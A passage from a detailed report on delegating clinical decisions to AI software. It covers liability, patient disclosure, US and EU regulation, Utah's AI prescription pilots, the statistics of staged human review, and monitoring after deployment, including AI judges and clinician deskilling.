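| Hospital, for its own conduct | Training, routing rules or local changes were at fault | The patient must show how the organisation failed |
| Developer | The software was defective or did worse than promised | Defects are hard to prove |
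| Shared insurance fund | Nobody can separate the causes | It is still only a proposal in Britain |

Responsibility for delegated decisions should be divided between the developer and the hospital, because the software can work exactly as documented while the hospital's rules send it the wrong patients. In the colitis example, the hospital should answer for leaving a question about diarrhoea off the form. But if the software cleared far more diseased slides than the developer had stated, the developer should pay. Some developers accept this risk. The maker of IDx-DR, software for diabetic eye disease, has said it carries malpractice insurance for the device's diagnoses.

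European Union law is about to make claims against developers easier. Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product even when it comes without hardware. It also lets courts presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and doesn't apply in Britain.

The division of liability could also affect how doctors work. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a clinic that decides what share of each loss its doctors must bear. They can quickly confirm the AI's advice and be right 90% of the time, or diagnose independently and be right 95% of the time. They choose the second only if:

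**doctor's share > cost of extra effort/(loss per error × gain in accuracy)**

With an effort cost of 60 and a loss of 2,000 per error, the threshold is 60/(2,000 × 0.05), or 60%. The clinic minimises its own costs by setting the share at 40%, so its doctors just confirm the advice. A share above 60% would make them diagnose independently, but that takes ten minutes per patient instead of five. At 50 patients an hour, the clinic would need at least nine doctors instead of five.

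These figures are assumptions. If confirmed advice were as accurate as a doctor's own diagnosis, no share of liability would make independent diagnosis worthwhile. The model still shows why a contract that makes doctors responsible for checking should also give them time to do it.

### What the written arrangement should contain

The arrangement should cover particular failures, because a sentence such as "the clinician remains responsible" doesn't help when no clinician saw the case. For the biopsy software, it might look like this:

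| Failure | Who answers | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The routing rules or request form omit something important | Hospital | Version of the rules and form |
| The referring doctor answers a question on the form wrongly | Doctor and employer | Completed form |
| The software clears a diseased slide, but its error rate is within the agreed limit | Hospital, which accepted that rate | Slide, score and software version |
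| The software's error rate is above the agreed limit | Supplier | Results of pathologists' re-reading |
| The supplier changes the software without notice | Supplier | Version log |
| A pathologist misreads a slide sent to her | Pathologist and employer | Her diagnosis before and after seeing the prediction |

This agreement settles which of the parties pays, but it can't take away a patient's right to sue any of them. The hospital should therefore look for clauses that would stop it or its clinicians from recovering money from the supplier. It also needs access to the supplier's logs, because it can't otherwise show that the software failed.

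The arrangement should name one person who can stop the software, and a deputy. It should also assign responsibility for answering alerts. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, a clinician asked who would be liable if a patient died after an alert that nobody answered because the clinician was off sick. Another felt less exposed if a whole care team could see the alert. But people who share an alert can easily leave it to each other, so the hospital should name who must respond on each shift and how quickly.

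### Whether to tell patients about advice

Many ethicists believe that clinicians must tell patients when software has advised them, and one group wrote that silence "may amount to a form of deceit". Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, disagrees. He considers only decision support, and rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose:

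- **Risk.** Software can be biased or fail in a new hospital, so patients should be able to decide whether to accept the danger. Hatherley replies that the hospital should fix unsafe software or stop using it. Asking patients to accept its faults shifts responsibility away from those who could correct them.
- **Rights.** Patients may have reasonable fears about AI's effect on society, and therefore a right to refuse it. Hatherley thinks this would let them refuse anything in healthcare that reasonably worries them. Hospitals might also need a second set of scanners without machine learning.
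- **Relevance to the decision.** Some patients might refuse treatment if they knew about the software. Hatherley points out that doctors don't disclose the textbooks or half-remembered lectures behind their advice either. Nor can patients' preferences settle the matter, since patients in a homophobic society might want to know whether their doctor was gay.
- **Autonomy.** This is the earlier concern about opaque software whose priorities the patient may not share. Hatherley replies that a doctor can still discuss every option, and that telling a patient "the AI said so" explains nothing.

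His reply about risk is a good reason not to substitute disclosure for testing, but a hospital can test the software and also tell patients about it. Surgeons tell patients about the remaining risks of an operation even after making it as safe as they can. The comparison with textbooks is less convincing when software gives a verdict on one patient, because that can sway a doctor more directly than a general recommendation.

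Disclosing every influence would be impossible, though. The Michigan surgeons described earlier didn't notice that the default number of opioid doses had changed, so they could hardly have told their patients. A general notice that the clinic uses software would be reasonable for most advice. The doctor should say more when the details could affect the patient's choice, for instance if the software ranked treatments by survival alone or is known to do badly in patients like this one.

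### What changes under delegation

Hatherley's replies mostly depend on a clinician forming her own judgment, which doesn't happen when the decision is delegated to software. He distinguishes a strong right to refuse any use of AI from a weaker right to refuse diagnosis or treatment planning done entirely by AI. His objections are to the strong right, so they don't rule out a duty to tell patients when software will decide alone.

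Telling patients that software may issue their report by itself also provides a safety check. If the woman with colitis knew that no pathologist had looked at her biopsy, she would have a reason to request a pathologist's review when her diarrhoea continued. Before the biopsy, the hospital could explain the software's role, how often it misses disease, how to request a pathologist, and which symptoms the patient should return with. The hospital shouldn't ask her to accept liability for the software's mistakes.

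There is more reason to ask patients about an automated biopsy report than about a blood count, which laboratories already do by machine without asking. A doctor usually interprets the blood count, whereas a "normal" biopsy report may end the search for a disease. Offering a pathologist would also add little work in the earlier example. If 5% of the 2,820 patients eligible for automatic release asked for one, pathologists would have about 140 extra slides, or five hours' work. A clinic that delegates because it has no specialist would have to refer patients who ask for one elsewhere, and should tell them how long they would wait.

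Some US states already require disclosure. A California law in force since January 2025 requires health facilities to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell patients that they do and to review the records the AI creates, whoever makes the final decision.

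Federal rules may follow. In October 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act. In *The PATIENT AI Act Needs a Patient Rights Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Stand for Health Freedom says it wants the act to require disclosure when AI materially influences care and consent when AI acts autonomously, with human care as an alternative.

### The FDA's test for decision support

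Under US law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA (2026) interprets in guidance reissued on January 29. The software must:

1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings and continuous glucose readings;
2. work from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines;
3. support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it;
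4. let her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the main change from the 2022 version is that the FDA will no longer enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions remains under full oversight because the clinician has no time to review the reasoning and automation bias is stronger. A program that predicts heart attacks in the next 24 hours is therefore a device, while one that estimates longer-term risk from similar data may be exempt from enforcement.

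Software that diagnoses or treats patients by itself can't meet the third and fourth conditions. A clinic delegating to such software should ask the supplier for the FDA authorisation and check that it covers use without a clinician, on the kinds of patients and equipment the clinic has. The biopsy software would be a device even if a pathologist read every slide, because it analyses images. But authorisation to assist a pathologist wouldn't cover reporting without one. FDA authorisation also doesn't replace state licensing law, which Utah had to waive for its prescription pilot.

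The guidance is not binding, although the four conditions are law. The rules for generative AI are still developing. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA has received hundreds of comments on how to approach generative AI in medical devices.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* places medical devices under the later date.

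From then on, Article 14 will require developers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee, override and stop. Under Article 26, a clinic will have to follow the instructions for use, appoint overseers with suitable training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Neither article appears to require a person to approve every output, so a clinic could still delegate if someone competent supervises the system. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including some emergency triage software, Article 26 will also require clinics to tell people that the system helps make decisions about them.

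Organisations that use AI must already support their staff's AI literacy under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which softened an earlier duty to ensure it. The regulation also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect bias. A clinic that delegates decisions to AI must also consider Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. If such a decision uses health data, the clinic will generally need the patient's explicit consent or a specific legal basis in the public interest.

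The overlap between AI law and device law may shrink. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for medical devices that use AI. The committee still wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices, and its vote doesn't change the current dates.

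### The US anti-discrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper checklists to AI. Since May 2025, the rule has required clinics to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

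A delegating clinic should therefore list these tools and record what it did about each one. The general ban on discrimination would also apply to a clinic that used the cost algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs, even though that algorithm did not use race. Comparing error rates between groups of patients, as in the earlier accuracy tests, would help the clinic find problems that a list of inputs misses. Its lawyers should confirm the rule's current wording before the clinic signs a contract, since a federal agency can amend its rules.

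### State limits on coverage denials

Several states restrict the use of algorithms to refuse payment for care. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary before an insurer can refuse it on that ground. Software used in the review must take into account the patient's own clinical circumstances and can't rely only on data about a group. A 2025 Texas law goes further and bars reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of a decision to refuse care.

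These laws mainly bind insurers and the companies that review requests on their behalf. A clinic or medical group that does this work for an insurer must also comply, so it could let software approve requests but would have to send possible refusals to a clinician. Other clinics can use the laws in appeals by asking who made the decision and whether that person read the patient's record. State limits generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans or employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, so the clinic should first check what kind of plan the patient has.

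## Reducing human review in stages

A hospital that delegates a task can reduce its clinicians' review in stages. Clinicians can start by approving every output before it takes effect, then check every output afterwards, and finally check only a sample. Utah has written this approach into public contracts with several companies. Other organisations can use these contracts as models and test whether the numbers in them justify each reduction in review.

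Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates each contract jointly with the agency that regulates the profession. The contract suspends enforcement of certain state rules for one company and one product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice or end it at any time.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals

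Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The company's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), carries signatures from October 2025 despite its title. The software may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The only painkillers the pilot excludes are controlled ones, such as opioids, although early news reports said that it excluded painkillers in general. Its list of about 190 medicines includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib.

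A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software then searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription. The patient answers questions about whether the medicine is working, side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and overdue laboratory tests. The software must pass the case to a physician if the answers conflict, the dose has changed or the patient may have a complication from the medicine. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

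The original contract reduces review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has sent it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of cases passed to physicians |

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no thresholds for passing. The state has since tightened the first step by requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medicines and the office's approval to move to phase 2.

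### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first results, which came out in May 2026. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. They asked for more information about the rest, and a second physician reviewed those cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. Physicians judged 69% of the software's escalations for clinical reasons to be correct and the other 31% to be overly cautious.

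Applied to 1,000 requests, and assuming that every escalation was clinical, those percentages give:

| Software's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure overstates agreement because second physicians read only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If they had also read the other 655 renewals and questioned one in twenty, they would have added about 33 disagreements. The 91% figure is a better measure of how often one physician agrees with the software.

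A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the renewal would have hurt anyone. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, rates the risks in these cases as generally mild and describes the software's caution as good. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the software to approve more requests. The 91% figure would then be out of date, because the software would be renewing prescriptions it now passes to a physician.

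After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software had found vulnerabilities.

### The medical board's objection

In a letter on April 20, 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories complained that the board had heard about the pilot only after it was live. They argued that every renewal requires a new judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that without one, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar argument in May.

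The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that physicians were still approving every renewal. It invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. Physician approval addresses the objection only in phase 1, because the software starts sending renewals without prior approval in phase 2.

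The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) accepted part of the board's case. Surescripts records which medicines a patient has collected, but it lacks the kidney tests and blood pressure readings that may show a medicine is no longer suitable. The memorandum acknowledges that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it recommends encouraging, not requiring, patients to share their full records or have a free video visit, because a strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah adults.

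The memorandum says that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it also proposes requiring recent blood tests for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and for three drugs that prevent blood clots. A hospital writing a similar list should check each medicine, since a general exclusion can miss drugs like these.

There is a good argument for making prescription renewals easier. Mello (2026) points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many patients struggle to reach or pay for a physician, and that many long-term prescriptions change little.

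The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. It also formed a working group with the board. In July, Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but physicians were still approving every renewal seven months after the launch. The contract's first year ended in October 2026, and extending it required a new decision by the office. Anyone citing the pilot as a precedent should check what the office decided.

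### Pilots with numerical pass marks

Legion Health's software renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to pass two tests. Physicians review the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the software passes if they agree with it in more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the threshold rises to more than 99%. Doctronic's early results would have failed the first test on either figure, 91% or 97%.

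Nolla Health's app starts patients on new treatment. Since October 5, 2026, it has scored patients' acne from photographs, combined the score with their medical history, and chosen from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay (2026). The pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it excludes pills, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems.

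| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians review every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Next 400 | Every prescription, weekly, after the app has sent it |
| 3 | All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists the conditions for advancing. Physicians must agree with at least 95% of prescriptions, and the app must not miss any "hard stops", which are patients it should send straight to a physician because they do not qualify for the drug. The second condition is stricter in one respect than a bar on serious adverse events, because prescribing an excluded cream to a pregnant woman counts as a failure even if it does no harm. But a severe reaction in a patient who did qualify would not count as a missed hard stop. Nolla must separately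 report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

The 95% pass mark is lower than Legion's, which seems reasonable because the creams' side effects are mostly redness, dryness or peeling. It is also close to what Nolla already expected, since the app agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in the company's own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

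UpDoc, the insulin software mentioned earlier, instead uses dose limits set by a clinician as a safeguard. If the clinician allowed 10 to 20 units, for example, the software could not tell the patient to take 40. A dose within the limits could still be dangerous for someone who has stopped eating, so a clinic may want both dose limits and staged review.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose physicians review 250 cases and find no harm. If the true rate of harm were 1.2%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 250 cases. The clean record is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1.2%, or 12 harmed patients per 1,000. A simple approximation works for any reasonably large number of cases:

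**highest plausible rate of harm = 3/number of cases without harm**

The table applies this to the stages with numerical pass marks and gives the 95% confidence interval for agreement when a company only just passes.

| Stage | Cases | Highest plausible rate if no harm occurs | Lowest passing result | Plausible range of true agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, stage 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 95 agree | 88.8–97.8% |
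| Legion, first review | 250 | 1.2% | 246 agree | 96.0–99.4% |
| Nolla, stage 2 | 400 | 0.7% | 380 agree | 92.4–96.7% |
| Legion, second review | 1,000 | 0.3% | 991 agree | 98.3–99.5% |

Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is thus compatible with a true agreement rate of roughly 89% to 98%. If physicians would agree with only 92% of Nolla's prescriptions in the long run, the app would have about an 18% chance of passing stage 1. At 96%, it would have about a 21% chance of failing.

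A stricter rule would require a result that software with exactly 95% agreement would rarely achieve, which means at most one disagreement in 100 cases or six in 250. Larger samples leave less to chance, so good software is more likely to pass and patients are safer.

A clean record during phase 1 is weaker evidence than this arithmetic suggests, because physicians stop bad renewals before patients receive them. The absence of harm reflects the work of both the software and the physicians. Reviewers should instead count the renewals that would probably have caused harm if nobody had intervened.

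A rule against missed hard stops can also be easy to pass by chance. If only five of Nolla's first 100 patients have a hard stop, catching all five is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 45%. Waiting for more such patients could take a long time, so a clinic could instead invent 60 test patients, each with a reason for a hard stop. Catching all 60 would put the plausible miss rate below 5%, although real patients may describe their problems less clearly.

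Several prescriptions for one patient also provide less information than the same number for different patients. Doctronic's contract counted patients, but the revised rule counts prescriptions, and Fierce Healthcare reports that many people return for a second or third. If the software overlooks one patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake with all of her medicines. A group of medicines could also reach 250 prescriptions largely through its most common drugs, leaving physicians with little evidence about the others.

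### Agreement with the company's own physicians

Doctronic's physicians produced the 91% and 97% figures. Their employer benefits if the pilot advances, which could make them more willing to approve borderline cases. But even impartial physicians could have agreed with a wrong decision, because they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If that information didn't show that a patient's kidneys were failing, the software and the physicians might both have approved her renewal.

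Physicians who see the software's recommendation before deciding may also defer to it. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 renewals, of which 40 are unsafe. A physician working alone would recognise 30 of the 40, but when she sees the recommendations first, she defers to the software on 40% of those 30 and stops only 18. If she accepts all the safe renewals, she agrees with the software in 982 cases, or 98.2%. The software would pass Legion's 98% test even though only 96% of its recommendations were safe.

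Comparing physicians with each other doesn't solve this, because two physicians who read the same incomplete history can both miss the same problem. According to the state's presentation, reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree among themselves, which suggests only that the software is no more erratic than a physician. Agreement rates can also understate the software's performance, since some of the physicians' objections may be wrong.

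A better test would use physicians with no ties to the company, who have the patient's full record and decide before seeing the software's recommendation. Staff could also contact patients later to ask about side effects and hospital visits. An analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* called for independent evaluation of the Doctronic pilot, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Utah has since begun one. It also plans to have outside evaluators examine new proposals. For Nolla, a physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews.

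### What a monthly sample finds

Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is harmful. A random sample of 100 has a 10% chance of including it. Over a year at that rate, the monthly samples have about a 72% chance of including at least one of the 12 harmful prescriptions. With a 5% sample, the minimum in Doctronic's contract, the chance falls to about 46%. Even when a sample includes a harmful prescription, the reviewer must recognise the error.

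Random samples are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If 5% of prescriptions were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain about five errors. A clinic can improve its chance of finding rare harm by reviewing more of the prescriptions where harm is more likely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prescriptions are for high-risk medicines, and a single harmful error has an 80% chance of being among them. Reviewing 80 of those and 20 of the other 900 gives a 64% chance of including the error, compared with 10% for a random sample of 100. Reviewing the 20 is still useful because the clinic may be wrong about which prescriptions are risky.

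### What a sound stage gate contains

A stage gate is the set of conditions that software must meet before clinicians reduce their review. The clinic should write it before the first case, and include:

1. The software version, medicines and patients it covers. If the company changes the software or makes it less cautious, the count starts again.
2. The number of cases, based on how much harm the clinic could accept. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 500 takes about 1,500 cases without a harmful recommendation.
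3. A pass mark that allows for chance, with separate results for high-risk medicines and patients.
4. A test of hard stops on enough real or invented patients to reveal a serious miss rate.
5. Independent reviewers who have the full record and reach their own decision first.
6. Follow-up with patients, at least until the renewed prescription runs out.
7. A named person who can refuse to advance even if the software passes. If results are missing, the current stage continues.
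8. The findings that would bring back full review, which the clinic will also need for long-term monitoring.

These conditions can make delegation impractical for some medicines. At three minutes each, reviewing 1,500 renewals takes a physician about 75 hours, which a large company could easily manage. But a small clinic that gets 20 requests a month for blood thinners would need more than six years to collect that many cases. The clinic would do better to keep a physician on those renewals and delegate renewals of medicines for which it could accept a higher error rate, such as hay fever tablets.

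## Monitoring after deployment and deciding when to stop

Software that passes every stage gate can still harm patients later. The patients may change, staff may record their care differently, or the supplier may update the model. Clinicians may stop checking the output or lose the skill to work without it. Once doctors treat patients because of a prediction, the hospital's records no longer show clearly whether the prediction was right. A hospital therefore has to keep measuring for as long as it uses the software, and decide beforehand which results would make it stop.

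### Changes in patients, records and software

*From Algorithm to Bedside* lists several causes of decline in a model's performance, including changes in coding, laboratory equipment, patients and earlier treatment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, models built on older data behaved unpredictably. The cause can be as small as nurses recording oxygen treatment in a different field.

Many changes after deployment are benign and need no action. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) distinguishes these from harmful shifts, which lower accuracy. Accuracy also varies by chance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 model whose AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. Someone who looked only at the worst weeks might have withdrawn the model unnecessarily.

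### When successful treatment makes a model look worse

A model can look less accurate because doctors act on its predictions and prevent the events, as in the earlier heart-attack example. A hospital needs a way to tell this apart from a real decline in accuracy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, so that staff can give fluids and a steroid early.

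In this invented example, such a model flags 100 of every 1,000 patients. In the middle column, early treatment prevents half of the shock cases among flagged patients. In the last column, the model has deteriorated and its alerts change nobody's treatment.

| Per 1,000 patients | Before staff see alerts | Treatment works | Model has deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop shock | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
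| Unflagged patients who develop shock | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 | 38 of 900 |
| All cases of shock | 58 | 38 | 58 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 53% | 34% |

When treatment works, 20 fewer patients go into shock, but positive predictive value and sensitivity both fall. Positive predictive value is the same in the last two columns, so a hospital can't use it to decide whether to keep or withdraw the model. The unflagged patients are a better guide, because the alerts don't affect their treatment. Their rate of shock stays at 2% when treatment works and rises to 4.2% when the model deteriorates.

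Retraining the model on the records in the middle column would be dangerous. The retrained model would predict a 20% risk for these flagged patients. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, the alerts would stop, and so would the early treatment that had lowered the risk.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers checking an algorithm's accuracy only on patients who received standard care, since extra treatment prompted by its predictions can't have changed their outcomes. This can mislead if doctors change which patients they give only standard care. *Feedback loops* also recommends recording how often clinicians act on the predictions. If they nearly always do, a fall in apparent accuracy may mean that the extra treatment is working.

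### Whether clinicians lose their skills

The best-known evidence of lost skill is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others.

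In the three months before they began using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Something other than the software may have caused the fall in adenoma detection. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The largest fall, 12.1 points, came at the centre that had started with the highest rate, which would be expected if that rate had been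 partly due to chance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were found about as often in both periods.

Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Reduced attention seems more likely, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to the software may become less focused and motivated without it.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argue that some loss may be acceptable. An endoscopist who relies on software to spot growths can pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs if the software is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling routine work or simulation with the software off. In the same correspondence, the study's authors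 replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

A Norwegian trial followed in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had the software, while they used it, and once they no longer had it. The trial counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so its rates can be compared only with each other.

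| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first and last phases. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors may have improved simply by doing more colonoscopies.

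Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is removed, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline at a Japanese centre where, for three years, only half of the endoscopy rooms had the software. Growing experience could have hidden a loss there too. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, says that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now" (Lenharo, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026), but a hospital can at least find out whether its own clinicians are affected.

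### How many hospitals monitor their tools

Most US hospitals report some monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals in a national survey used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. Of those, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, and 58% had done so for all or most. Another 18% didn't know.

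Later papers, including *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, give 58.1% as the share of hospitals that monitor. This appears to be the share that monitor all or most of their models, so it understates how many do any monitoring. But the survey results don't show how thorough the monitoring was, and a single check a year after launch might count. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated.

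Hospitals also have little research to guide them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, concludes that future studies need to clarify which measures should trigger action. The limits a hospital sets therefore depend partly on its judgement of how much harm it can accept.

### A monitoring schedule

The main mistake to avoid is measuring only what the computer records automatically. Counts of alerts and overrides are cheap, but they don't show whether the advice was right. For the biopsy software described earlier, which releases some normal reports without a pathologist, a reasonable schedule would be:

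| Measure | How often | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data, rejected slides and share of slides released | Weekly | A new scanner, a changed form or overconfident scores |
| Output on a fixed set of reference slides | Weekly and after every update | An unannounced change to the software |
| Disease in a random sample of released slides | Monthly | More missed disease |
| Overrides, and errors among the predictions that pathologists accepted | Monthly | Better or worse advice, or less checking |
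| Calibration and results for each subgroup | Every three months | A problem that the average hides |
| Pathologists' accuracy without the software | Twice a year | Loss of skill |
| Serious harm to a patient | Immediately | Possible need to stop |

The pathologists who re-read the sample shouldn't know what the software decided. The hospital can check results separately for the subgroups it named before launch, such as older patients, and for each scanner and referring clinic. If only 30 re-read slides a month come from one clinic, the hospital will need to combine most of a year's data before that clinic's results mean much.

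The contract should specify who collects each measure. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends dividing this work explicitly between the supplier and the organisation that uses the software.

#### Software that grades other software

Language models produce too much text for clinicians to check it all. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that one supplier's software drafts notes for more than a million visits a week. Some teams therefore use an "AI judge", a second model that grades the first one's output.

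Judges can miss the errors that matter most. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs could barely tell a complete note from one with a fact removed. A judge might well pass a note that left out the instruction to seek emergency care when chest pain returns. In another evaluation, judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

The judge can also change while the clinical software stays the same. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, the judge confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under one wording of its instruction and 79.0% under another. A hospital that uses a judge should regularly run it on notes that clinicians have already graded, and have clinicians read a random sample of the notes it passes.

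### Keeping a comparison

A comparison group helps separate the software's effect from other changes, such as a shift toward healthier patients. Setting one up for the biopsy software is easy and fairly safe, because pathologists can read a random share of the eligible slides without seeing its output.

Withholding useful alerts is harder to justify. If the hospital in the shock example hid the alerts for 10 of the 100 flagged patients each month, about 48 of those 120 patients would develop shock over a year, compared with 24 if staff had seen the alerts. A comparison that leads to 24 extra cases of shock makes sense only while there is real doubt about the benefit. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes a similar tension between estimating a model's performance and limiting patients' exposure to a faulty model. Introducing the alerts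 ward by ward, as suggested earlier, would avoid withholding them permanently.

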